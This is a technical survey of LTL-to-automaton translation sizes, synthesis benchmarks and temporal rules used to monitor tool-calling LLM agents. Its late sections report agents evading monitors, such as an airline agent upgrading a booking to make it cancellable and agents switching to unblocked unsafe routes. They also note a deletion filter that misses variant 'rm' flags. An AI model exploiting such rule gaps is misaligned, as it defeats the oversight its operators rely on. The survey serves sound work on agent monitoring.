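Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step, and h means "heads". The formula X h ∨ X ¬h is true if the next toss is heads or tails, so its probability is 1. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the outcome and check it one step later. This automaton is correct because every execution has an accepting run. But in the product with the coin, the guess comes before the toss and is right only half the time, so a program that looks for the best way to guess would report a probability of 1/2. Adding the probabilities of both guesses would work here, but in other automata it would count an execution twice if it has two accepting runs.

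Reactive synthesis has the same problem. It is treated as a game played on the automaton, in which the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting run is accepting. With a nondeterministic automaton, the controller would also have to choose the run, and a wrong guess about future inputs could lose the game even though its outputs satisfy the specification.

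A live monitor that uses a nondeterministic automaton must track every state the automaton could be in. This amounts to running a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the original states. The monitor stores only the current set, so an automaton with 22 states needs only 22 bits of memory. Synthesis and probability calculations, however, may have to explore many of the possible sets.

Determinism also requires more complicated acceptance conditions, as Sickert explains in *A Unified Translation of Linear Temporal Logic to ω-Automata* (2019). No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the executions that satisfy FG p. Such an automaton would have to visit an accepting state after a long enough stretch of p, because p might hold from then on. It would then also accept an execution in which p fails after every such visit. Translators therefore use conditions such as Rabin acceptance,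 which consists of pairs of sets of states. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often.

### The doubly exponential bound

For a formula of size n, a nondeterministic automaton may need a state for each of up to 2^n sets of pending formulas. A deterministic automaton cannot choose between alternatives, so each state must record every set that is still possible, which gives up to 2^(2^n) combinations. For n = 5, there are up to 32 sets and about 4.3 billion combinations. The states must also track the acceptance condition, so the full bound is 2^(2^O(n)).

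Some formulas need a deterministic automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo et al., 2026) describes a family of such formulas, corrected from one by Kupferman and Rosenberg. Each formula describes a list of n-letter words made of a's and b's, followed by a separator and one more word that must already be in the list. A deterministic automaton has to record which of the 2^n possible words have appeared, so it needs at least about 2^(2^n) states, although the size of the formula is only proportional to n.

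For a similar, slightly longer formula with n = 3, Spot produces a nondeterministic automaton with 1,381 states, and the smallest deterministic one has 6,207. Like the binary counters, these formulas come from theorists, and none of the patterns in the 1999 survey resembles them.

### Fixed delays again

A much simpler formula also causes exponential growth. Let p mean "a valve opens" and q "an alarm sounds". The formula

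F(p ∧ X^k q)

says that at some point a valve opens and an alarm sounds exactly k steps later. It has the same form as the negation of a fixed-delay requirement, so a nondeterministic automaton can guess the right opening and needs only k + 2 states.

Any opening in the last k steps might be followed by an alarm at the right time, so the state of a deterministic automaton must record whether p was true at each of those steps. By the same argument with prefixes and continuations as for the scheduler, this takes 2^k states, plus one for executions that have already satisfied the formula.

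| Delay k | Formula size | Nondeterministic states | Deterministic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 33 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 24 | 22 | 1,048,577 |

Müller and Sickert (2017) point out in *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* that reversing the acceptance condition of a deterministic automaton gives an automaton for the negation with the same states, so a formula and its negation are equally hard to translate into deterministic automata. A model checker needs only 22 states to check that every request gets an answer exactly 20 steps later, but a synthesis tool that builds the whole deterministic automaton needs at least a million. The same applies when 20 tasks may finish in any order.

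Deadlines are far more common in the industrial collections, and they do not have this problem because the automaton that tracks the oldest open request is already deterministic.

### Measured sizes

*Comparison of LTL to Deterministic Rabin Automata Translators* (Blahoudek, Křetínský and Strejček, 2013) was the first large comparison of newer deterministic translators. It used 67 formulas from BEEM and from the pattern templates of Dwyer and colleagues, without negating them, since applications that need determinism usually need an automaton for the formula itself.

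One of the tools, ltl2dstar, takes a Büchi automaton from another translator and makes it deterministic with Safra's construction, a general method that follows all runs at once and records which of them keep visiting accepting states. For 36 of the formulas it was the only usable tool, because the others accepted only restricted classes of formulas. The results depended heavily on the translator that supplied the Büchi automaton:

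| Source of the Büchi automaton | Total deterministic states, 36 formulas | Mean (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2BA | 135,250 | 3,757 |
| LTL3BA | 33,927 | 942 |
| LTL3BA, deterministic setting | 2,768 | 77 |
| Spot 1.1.3 | 386 | 11 |

The large totals probably come from a few formulas, since LTL2BA's peak memory use was more than 20 times its average. With Spot, the automata for all 67 formulas averaged 8.5 states. Determinism had seemed to require large automata for ordinary formulas mainly because small amounts of unnecessary nondeterminism in the Büchi automaton multiplied during determinization.

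Strong fairness, which requires every process that asks infinitely often to succeed infinitely often, was harder. For two processes, the formula is (GF p₁ → GF q₁) ∧ (GF p₂ → GF q₂), which has size 15. Its deterministic automaton had 11,324 states with LTL2BA, 4,307 with Spot and 18 with LTL3DRA, a tool that avoids Safra's construction. Six of the eight tool settings failed to produce an automaton for three processes within two hours.

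Four years later, Müller and Sickert tested their translator Delag on 94 formulas from the literature. Delag splits a formula into parts, translates each with a suitable method and combines the results. Its automata use Emerson-Lei acceptance, a general type of condition that later versions of Spot also support.

| Translator | At most 3 states | At most 4 | At most 10 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
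| Delag | 36 | 59 | 87 | 7 |
| Spot | 37 | 60 | 89 | 5 |
| Rabinizer | 35 | 53 | 84 | 10 |

With Spot, 95% of the deterministic automata had at most ten states, the same share as in the 2010 tables of nondeterministic automata. The two sets of formulas overlap but are not identical, and the acceptance conditions differ. Still, determinism seems to add few states for most of these formulas.

The same study includes a family on which Spot did very badly. It alternates between two kinds of fairness condition, and for n = 3 the formula is

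(FG a₃ ∧ GF b₃) ∨ ((FG a₂ ∨ GF b₂) ∧ ((FG a₁ ∧ GF b₁) ∨ FG a₀ ∨ GF b₀)).

Spot's translator, ltl2tgba, produced 7 states for n = 1 and 21,889 for n = 3, where the formula has size 31. For n = 4, it exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or 10 GB. Delag needed one state every time, because the acceptance condition can copy the structure of the formula. Müller and Sickert designed the family to demonstrate this difference, so it is poor evidence of what engineers write. They cite the 2016 paper on Spot 2.0 but don't specify which release of Spot they ran.

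According to Duret-Lutz and colleagues, Spot now uses a generalised form of Delag's method, so current releases should avoid most of this growth if the user accepts an Emerson-Lei condition. Synthesis tools usually need a parity condition, which is more restrictive, and converting to it can add many states again. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2017 test with a current version of Spot.

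Moving complexity into the acceptance condition does not always save time. Müller and Sickert used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to check strong fairness for two stations in a wireless network protocol. Computing the maximum probability took 5.7 seconds with Delag's one-state automaton and 273.8 seconds with Spot's 32-state automaton. Computing the minimum probability took 42.6 seconds with Delag's one-state automaton and 6.8 seconds with Spot's five-state automaton. A shortcut in PRISM's search worked only with Spot's acceptance condition.

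### Obligations and Spot 2.15

Obligations, the Boolean combinations of properties that a finite prefix can refute or confirm, are much easier to make deterministic. Duret-Lutz and colleagues counted them in several collections:

| Collection | Formulas | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern templates of Dwyer and colleagues | 55 | 40 |
| Somenzi and Bloem | 27 (25 in the main text) | 16 |
| Etessami and Holzmann | 12 | 5 |
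| BEEM | 20 | 10 |
| Liberouter | 55 | 30 |
| Synthesis competition | 959 | at least 262 |

The competition figure of 27% is a lower bound because Spot could not classify 296 of the 959 specifications, some of which were too large to process within a minute. The true share could be as high as 58%.

The count for the pattern templates overstates how common obligations are in practice, because the global response requirement G(p → F q) is not an obligation and made up 43% of the specifications in the 1999 survey. It still has a deterministic Büchi automaton with two states, so a formula need not be an obligation to have a small deterministic automaton.

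Like Spot's older translator, the new construction labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied, but it keeps alternatives together instead of choosing between them. Take ψ = F(p ∧ X q), the formula with a delay of one step:

1. The automaton starts in state ψ. On a letter without p, ψ remains.
2. On a letter with p, either q must hold next or the automaton must wait for another p. A nondeterministic automaton would choose one. The deterministic automaton moves to a single state labeled q ∨ ψ.
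3. From q ∨ ψ, a letter with q satisfies the formula, so the automaton moves to the state "true" and stays there. Without q, it returns to ψ if p is false and stays in q ∨ ψ if p is true.

This gives the three states in the table of delays. To decide whether a state is accepting, the translator replaces each outermost G or "weak until" subformula with "true" and each outermost F or "until" subformula with "false", then evaluates the result. A state labeled G a ∨ F b is therefore accepting, while ψ is not. This rule works because, for obligations, states that can reach one another are either all accepting or all rejecting.

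The labels could grow without limit, so the translator treats each outermost temporal subformula as a Boolean variable and merges labels that are equivalent as Boolean formulas. It stores the transitions in decision diagrams that test one proposition at a time and end in the name of the next state. States with similar transitions share parts of these diagrams. Finally, the translator minimises the automaton, as earlier versions of Spot did for obligations.

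Duret-Lutz and colleagues tested the construction on 494 formulas whose syntax alone shows that they are obligations. Of these, 310 were instances of 17 scalable families, 76 came from the literature and 108 from the synthesis competition. Spot 2.15, which includes the construction, was clearly faster overall than the previous method and two other translators. On the scalable families it was often about ten times faster or more. Minimizing the automata added almost no time.

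The exceptions were the two doubly exponential families. For the n = 3 formula, whose automaton has 6,207 states, the old method was faster because the new one first built 7,559 states and spent much of its time comparing labels. The 76 formulas from the literature were easy for all the tools, so the improvement matters mostly for larger specifications.

Spot's synthesis tool, ltlsynt, gained even more on the 108 competition specifications because it can solve the game directly on the decision diagrams while building them, and stops once it has determined the winner. Only 110 of the 959 competition specifications have the required syntax, so most do not benefit directly.

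### Avoiding full determinisation

**Limit-deterministic automata.** For probabilistic models, an automaton can have limited nondeterminism. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton makes no more choices once it has reached an accepting state. For FG p, it can wait in one state and then move to a second, where it accepts only if p holds from then on. In a finite probabilistic model, it can delay this move until the system has entered a part where p always holds, so the choice does not lower the probability of acceptance. Not every limit-deterministic automaton is suitable, as the coin example shows, but Sickert constructs ones that work for probabilistic models and for synthesis. Their size is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

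**GR(1).** Many synthesis tools avoid the general problem by restricting the specification. GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", allows formulas of the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ),

together with rules about the initial state and about single steps of the environment and the controller. Engineers can express a response requirement by adding a variable w for "a request is waiting". A step rule keeps w up to date, and the controller must make w false infinitely often. Fifty such requirements add 50 variables, and a tool can handle sets of their 2^50 combinations symbolically without listing them. Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe GR(1) as one of the two major successes in synthesis, along with a version of LTL for finite executions. The restriction does exclude some useful requirements, such as a guarantee of strong fairness for several processes.

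If different parts of a specification control different outputs, ltlsynt solves each part separately, even if the parts share inputs. For example, if ten such parts each have a deterministic automaton with ten states, the separate automata have 100 states in total, while a combined one could have 10^10. In the competition's "Gamelogic" specification, three of the four parts are obligations even though the whole is not, so the faster method for obligations applies to most of it.

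A tool can build the deterministic automaton piece by piece and stop when it has enough to decide the game. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) uses machine learning to choose which states to build next. A model trained on artificial specifications estimates from the states' labels which moves are likely to win. A poor estimate slows the tool down but cannot produce a wrong answer, because the tool still has to solve the game.

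### Specifications that still defeat synthesis tools

A specification is realisable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the inputs are. Deciding this is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some specifications. Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on the 1,585 benchmarks from the 2025 edition of SYNTCOMP, the annual synthesis competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

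| Tool | Realisability decided | Circuit or proof of impossibility produced |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

All the tools solved 924 of the benchmarks (58%) in under ten seconds, and 128 (8%) were not solved by any tool. These results predate the new construction in ltlsynt. Most of the collection can therefore be solved despite the doubly exponential worst case, but a substantial group of specifications remains unsolved, unlike in the tests of single formulas.

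Organisers need difficult benchmarks to distinguish the tools, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often synthesis fails in practice. Some benchmarks also repeat a specification with a larger parameter, such as more clients for one shared resource. Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that the first version of SemML failed on at least 50 specifications in the 2025 competition because they were too long to pass on a command line. This was a minor technical fault, but it shows that complete synthesis specifications can be far longer than the formulas of about ten symbols in the industrial catalogues.

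*Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) avoids constructing the deterministic automaton by having large language models write a circuit in the hardware language Verilog directly from the specification. A model checker tested the circuit and returned a counterexample if it found an error. If the language model classified the specification as unrealisable, it had to write a strategy for the environment instead, which the model checker also tested.

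GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 competition benchmarks at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections, compared with 1,297 for ltlsynt and 1,295 for SemML 1.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 1,193 to 1,355. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the language models used their highest reasoning settings and may have seen some of the public benchmarks during training, although an incorrect circuit would still fail the model checker.

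This approach replaces synthesis with a language model's guess followed by model checking, which needs only a nondeterministic automaton for the negated specification. It avoids the second exponential blowup when the guess is correct, but gives no answer when the model keeps failing. GPT-5.5 left 119 benchmarks unsolved, and it is unclear how many of them are among the 128 that all four conventional tools failed to solve.

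## Whether specifications for AI systems would stay short

Most of the formulas counted so far describe circuits, protocols, cars and controllers. Since 2025, researchers have also written temporal rules for agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a task in ordinary language, and the model chooses which tools to call to do things like look up a booking, write a file or send an email. Each call is one step of an execution, and the rules restrict the order of the calls and the data passed between them.

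### Ninety-eight rules for tool calls

The fullest published list comes from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, who describe a system that verifies an agent's plan in advance and then checks every call as the agent makes it. They wrote 24 rules for an airline's customer service, 33 for an online shop and 41 for a mixture of file, database, email and programming tools. The rules are in first-order logic, which can express "for every call" and "there is a call". One of them requires the agent to read an email before deleting it:

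∀c: delete_email. ∃c′: read_email. c′ ≺ c ∧ (c and c′ concern the same email).

The symbol ≺ means "happens before". For a single email, this is the global precedence pattern ¬d W r, where d is deleting the email and r is reading it. The formula has size 4.

Sorting the 98 rules by the calls they refer to gives the following counts.

| The rule refers to | Airline | Shop | Other tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
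| Earlier calls | 24 | 31 | 25 | 80 |
| Only the call itself | 0 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| A later call | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Rules about earlier calls make up 82% of the list, whereas precedence accounted for only 5% of the 1999 survey and response for 44%. The purpose of the rules probably explains the difference. A monitor can block a call that lacks a required earlier step, but it cannot enforce "after writing a file, read it back" by blocking a call, because the agent may still read the file later. The system checks its two response rules in the plan and again when the task ends.

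None of the 98 rules needs an automaton that counts steps. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but a tool calculates the hours, and the rule only tests whether the result is at most 24. Checking the rule "at most three gift cards per booking" requires counting entries within one call.

One of the longest rules permits a cancellation only if the booking is at most 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the passenger has insurance. Let c mean "cancel", g "look up the reservation", and h, a, b and i the four findings that would permit the cancellation. For one reservation whose details do not change, the rule is

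G(c → (O g ∧ O(h ∨ a ∨ b ∨ i))),

where O ("once") means "at this or some earlier step". The formula has size 14, and a deterministic automaton for it needs at most five states.

### Four other systems

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, whose rules use five building blocks: Forall, Exists, Before, After and Seq. One rule for a shop requires the agent to look up the customer by email before it retrieves an order. The lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist and it must belong to that customer. For one order, this is again a precedence formula, of size 4 if the successful lookup counts as a single proposition and size 10 if the lookup and its three conditions count separately. The language has no "next" operator, so it cannot express fixed delays, which can make the automaton exponentially large even when the formula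 is short.

VIGIL, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present, enforces the written instructions that come with packaged agent skills. Their main example is a set of programs that find moving objects in dashcam video. It has four rules, of sizes 4, 5, 5 and 7. The longest says that if an intermediate result x needs validation, the agent must validate x before another program uses it:

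G((needs validation(x) ∧ use(x)) → O valid(x)).

The system supports precedence, response and absence, three of the eight patterns from 1999.

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a language model to review an agent's completed runs and propose LTL rules that would have prevented wasted or invalid actions. It was tested on household tasks and on mining a diamond in Minecraft. Every proposed rule has the form G(condition → X action), which allows or forbids an action at the step after the condition holds. For example, the rule that an agent with a wooden pickaxe must not make another at the next step is a formula of size 6. If the model proposes one condition for each observed state, a run of N steps yields at most N rules. The household tasks took 14.6 steps on average.

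*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule in the future. It describes each situation with a list of yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on", and uses recorded runs to learn the probabilities of moving between situations. The basic requirement is that no execution ever reaches an unsafe state. In the branching-time logic CTL, this is AG ¬unsafe, which has size 3 if AG counts as one operator.

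| System | Example for one object or situation | Size | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | Read an email before deleting it | 4 | Program verifier before the run, direct evaluation during it |
| Agent-C | Identify the customer before retrieving an order | 4, or 10 with all conditions | Solver |
| VIGIL | Validate a result before using it | 7 | Solver |
| LogicGuard | Do not make a second wooden pickaxe | 6 | Büchi automaton built by Spot |
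| ProbGuard | Never reach an unsafe state | 3 | Probability calculation on a learned model |

These sizes are close to those of ordinary industrial requirements. Only LogicGuard translates its rules into Büchi automata, although ProbGuard also uses a monitor automaton for some driving rules.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that the bottleneck is specification, which comes before the translation to automata. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions that language models wrote in PDDL, a planning language for describing actions and goals, had the intended meaning. This figure does not directly measure errors in temporal formulas. The review gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

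### Why most of these tools need no automaton

A model checker uses an automaton because it has to cover every execution of a system, whereas a monitor checks a single finite execution that has already been recorded. To check an LTL formula on that execution, a program can work backwards from the last step and record whether each subformula holds at each step. For ten subformulas and 100 steps, it records 1,000 truth values. The work is proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the run, with no exponential growth.

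First-order rules take more computation to check because the program may have to try combinations of calls. With m calls and k nested quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), there are up to m^k combinations. None of the 98 rules nests more than three quantifiers, and He and colleagues limited each task to 100 steps, so a rule requires at most a million combinations. It usually requires far fewer because each quantifier covers only the calls to particular tools. He and colleagues report that the checks took negligible time compared with running the language model.

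Agent-C has the harder task of checking whether the run so far, together with the proposed call, can still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. It passes the rules and the recorded calls to Z3, a solver for logical formulas with numbers and text, with a two-minute limit. Using the model Qwen3-32B, Kamath and colleagues measured an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with the checks and 333 seconds without them. These times also include the language model's work, including any calls it had to regenerate, so they do not isolate the solver's time.

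Checking a plan in advance means covering many possible executions. In one system, a plan is a small graph of steps and conditions, and the program verifier Dafny checks every path through it. The system rejects plans with loops, which keeps the paths finite. When the planner could use ready-made parts for standard procedures, the median plan had 8 states and 65 of 68 plans passed. Without those parts, the median was 11 states and 38 of 60 passed. Longer plans were therefore already a problem at around 11 states, a size that would be tiny for an automaton built from the rules.

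Rules like LogicGuard's could still lead to exponential growth if they were combined into a single deterministic automaton. Suppose an agent has 20 rules, each with its own condition and its own forbidden action. The combined automaton must track which conditions held at the previous step, so it needs at least 2^20 states. Twenty separate automata need three states each: condition absent, condition present and rule broken.

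### Approving the deletion of files

In the mixed tool set, the rule for deleting a file through the file tool requires only that the agent has listed some directory earlier. A second rule protects files with certain extensions. One listing at the start of the task therefore satisfies the first rule for every later deletion. A company would probably want a stricter rule that forbids the agent from deleting a file until someone has approved that deletion.

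For file i, let aᵢ mean "someone approves the deletion of file i" and dᵢ "the agent deletes file i". The rule is

¬dᵢ W aᵢ.

A deterministic automaton for one file has three states. It starts in "not approved", moves to "approved" when it reads aᵢ, and moves to "violated" if it reads dᵢ without an approval. It never leaves "approved" or "violated" once it gets there.

For n files, the specification is a conjunction of n such formulas and has size 5n − 1. A single deterministic automaton has to record which files have approval:

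1. It needs a state for each set of approved files, which makes 2^n states, and one more for "violated".
2. No two of the sets can share a state. If file i is in one set and not in the other, deleting file i at the next step is allowed after the first and forbidden after the second.
3. The smallest automaton therefore has exactly 2^n + 1 states.

Separate monitors have three states each, or 3n in total.

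| Files | Formula size | One deterministic automaton | Separate monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 24 | 33 | 15 |
| 10 | 49 | 1,025 | 30 |
| 20 | 99 | 1,048,577 | 60 |

Both versions detect the same violations, but the single automaton lists every possible combination of approvals in advance, while the monitors store only the current one. A program would probably keep a list of approved files and check it before each deletion. Even with a million files, one bit per file takes 125 kilobytes.

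A model checker that verifies the agent's program against all 20 rules doesn't need the large automaton either, because it translates their negation, "the agent deletes some file without approval". A nondeterministic automaton can guess at the start which file that will be and track only that file, so it needs at most 22 states. The large automaton matters if a tool has to build a controller for all the rules at once, or if the rules are assumptions about what another program does.

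More realistic versions of the rule are longer without necessarily having larger automata. An approval might lapse when someone edits the file. With e for an edit, the rule for one file becomes

G(d → (¬e S a)),

where S ("since") means that a held at some step and e has not held after it. The size rises from 4 to 7, but the automaton still has three states. Exempting temporary files adds a few more symbols and no states, because the monitor can test this at the moment of deletion.

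Some conditions do make the automaton for a single rule large. Suppose a deletion needs approval from any five of ten managers. The automaton for one file must record which managers have approved it, because a second approval from the same person doesn't count. It needs one state for each of the 386 sets of fewer than five managers, one for "enough approvals" and one for "violated", so the smallest deterministic automaton has 388 states. If the rule required all ten managers, an engineer could split it into ten rules with three states each. With five of ten, no particular manager has to approve, so the rule can't be split as simply. A program that doesn't list the states can still store the approvals in ten bits.

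### Robots and road vehicles

Robots have a longer history of temporal specifications than language-model agents do. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Most of the basic templates are short, and several have the same form as formulas in earlier sections:

- **Visit** sends a robot to several places in any order: F l₁ ∧ … ∧ F lₙ.
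- **Sequenced visit** fixes the order: F(l₁ ∧ F(l₂ ∧ … F lₙ)).
- **Patrolling** repeats the visits forever: GF l₁ ∧ … ∧ GF lₙ.
- **Delayed reaction** is the response pattern: G(p → F q).

A mission to visit n places in any order has the same formula as the scheduler's requirement. Planners translate this formula without negating it, so the automaton needs 2^n states. A basic robotic mission can therefore cause this exponential growth, while a basic rule for tool calls causes it only when combined with other rules.

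Whether this matters depends on what the planner has to find. If any route will do and the robot can always get from any place to any other, it can plan the trips one at a time, without the combined automaton. Finding the shortest route through all the places is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is hard for any method, so the logic is then not the only source of difficulty.

Traffic rules for autonomous vehicles have more complicated propositions, and some have time limits. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalise rules from German traffic law, an international convention and court decisions. Their rule on keeping a safe distance makes an exception for a vehicle that has just cut in, because the driver behind needs time to restore the gap. In simplified notation, it says

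G((s ∧ f ∧ ¬O≤t(c ∧ Y ¬c)) → k).

The proposition s means the other vehicle is in the same lane, f means it is in front, c means it is cutting in, and k means the distance is safe. The O≤t part means the other vehicle began to cut in within the last t seconds. The formula has size 14 if the time limit counts as part of the operator.

With a limit of three seconds and steps of a tenth of a second, a deterministic automaton needs about 60 states for one neighbouring vehicle, nearly all of them to track the time since that vehicle cut in. Ten vehicles need ten copies, or about 600 states, but a single automaton for all ten could need about 60^10 states. Most of the engineering work is in determining k, because the safe distance depends on both vehicles' speeds, how hard they can brake and how quickly the driver or computer reacts.

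For their driving experiments, Wang and colleagues took traffic rules from LawBreaker, a framework for testing vehicles against traffic laws. Some of these rules require a response within a time limit. They run a monitor automaton alongside the learned probability model and treat breaking such a rule as another kind of unsafe state. The requirement stays short, and the automaton tracks the time limit. At a setting that produced no false alarms, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation.

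They also describe a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If u means "the stove is on and the robot is outside the kitchen" and each step lasts one second, then u must never hold for 601 steps in a row. The plain LTL formula for this rule has size 1,803, and its smallest deterministic automaton has 602 states. With one-minute steps, the size falls to 33 and the number of states to 12.

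### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of defining harm

All these rules concern a known set of tools, places or vehicles. A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
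- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Specifications can also be more or less complete, so a system's first guarantee could cover one particular danger without a general definition of harm.

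The temporal part of such a specification could be very short. If h means "a serious harm occurs", the requirement is G ¬h, of size 3, and the automaton for its negation has two states. Replacing h with a list of a million specific harms would make the formula millions of symbols long, but the automaton would still have two states as long as each harm can be recognised from a single state of the system. The model checker would only have to evaluate a longer test.

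Critics doubt that anyone can supply the test or the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to the symbols in a model, not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough. For example, the specification "the laboratory machine never produces a dangerous pathogen" has one temporal operator, but deciding whether a DNA sequence is dangerous requires knowing how the resulting organism would behave in the human body and spread between people.

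Supporters can reply that a specification may be stricter than necessary. It could restrict the machine to sequences on an approved list, since a program can check whether a sequence is on the list without predicting an epidemic. This avoids having to define harm, but it also blocks harmless sequences missing from the list. Such a substitute is harder to find for a general assistant, because the same message can be helpful in one situation and harmful in another.

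The disagreement is about whether the propositions and the model can be accurate, and neither side's argument depends on the size of a Büchi automaton. An automaton could still grow if harm depends on what happened earlier. For example, sharing medical records is harmful if the patient has not consented. The rule "share no patient's records before that patient consents" has the same structure as the rule for deleting files, and the same numbers of states.

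### Where additional length would go

A specification for a more general AI system could become longer in several ways, with very different effects on the automata.

| Source of length | Rules checked separately | All rules in one deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| More rules | States add up | States can multiply |
| Longer tests behind propositions | No additional states | No additional states |
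| The same rule for n people or objects | n copies | Up to exponential in n |
| A deadline of k steps | About k states per rule | Independent deadlines multiply |
| Exceptions that depend on the current step | No additional states | No additional states |
| Exceptions that depend on earlier events | Up to twice as many states per remembered event | The same, on top of the growth from other rules |
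| Assumptions about the environment | Can be exponential, because every check includes them | Can be exponential |

Rules about pairs or larger groups need more copies. A rule that applies to every pairing of 1,000 employees with 10,000 files has 10 million copies, but a program can wait to create the monitor for each pair until that employee first touches that file. If the number of objects has no limit, no finite formula of plain LTL covers them all, and the rule needs a logic with quantifiers, as in Soteria and Agent-C.

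One view is that the temporal structure will stay simple and that the hard part is the propositions and the world model. The 98 agent rules support this view. One of them forbids "destructive" deletion commands, which it recognises by the strings `rm -rf`, `rm -fr`, `rm -f /` and `rm -r /`. Its temporal part is a single "always". The test misses `rm -r -f reports`, which also deletes a whole directory. A better test would be longer but would leave the automaton unchanged.

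A shop's refund rule in Agent-C has a similar weakness. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. For gift cards, the printed condition tests only whether the payment's identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't test whether the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool may check this itself.

The results for VIGIL also suggest that errors arise mainly outside the temporal checking. VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations in 152 labelled runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver gives an exact answer for a given rule and list of events, so most of the errors probably arose when the system turned written instructions into rules or tool calls into events.

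The opposing view is that agents in open environments need long lists of assumptions and exceptions, because nobody can foresee every situation. Experience with ordinary requirements supports this somewhat. At Bosch, an outsider wrote a formula of size 4 for a requirement, while an engineer who knew the product wrote one of size 9 because he or she added conditions that the written requirement left out.

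Agents can also find gaps that a human employee would not use. In one test that He and colleagues ran without a monitor, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues classify this as a violation, but the cancellation rule as printed requires only an earlier lookup that returned "business". The agent would have met this condition if it had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

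To close the gap, the rule should count business class only if the agent has not itself changed the cabin. This adds a few symbols to the rule and one more event for its automaton to track, so the automaton at most doubles in size, which is harmless. Twenty independent exceptions of this kind in the same rule could multiply the number of states by about a million, unless an engineer can split the rule or some of the events have the same effect. In the original rule, for instance, the automaton needs only one bit to track both insurance and business class, because either is sufficient.

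Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which this kind of evasion was common. Even when a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, the agents in most settings finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation, because they switched to unsafe routes that the monitor did not block. Each route engineers discover may lead to another rule or exception. As long as these are separate rules about tool calls, the total size of their automata is only the sum of the individual sizes.

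Assumptions about the environment are the more likely source of exponential growth, and current systems mostly keep them out of the formulas. He et al. assume that every tool does what its description promises. Kamath et al. assume that no other process changes the data the tools use. VIGIL relies on a complete record of the agent's actions, although it cannot see what happens inside a script. In an open environment, other people edit the same files, websites change and tools fail. If an engineer stated in LTL that each of 20 independent tools eventually answers every call, the Büchi automaton for that assumption would have at least 2^20 states.

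Describing the environment in a separate model keeps the formula short, but the model can grow large instead. ProbGuard describes a situation with n yes-or-no statements, which allow up to 2^n situations, and removes those that cannot occur. The requirement has size 3 regardless of n.

The available examples provide little evidence about which view would be right for a general assistant, since they come from narrow tasks: 50 airline and 114 shop scenarios, household chores, a video game, and office and programming work with a fixed set of tools. He and colleagues chose 43 of the 108 tasks in the mixed benchmark and formalised only rules that a monitor can check from the record of tool calls. The list therefore has no formula to measure for instructions such as "do not mislead the customer".
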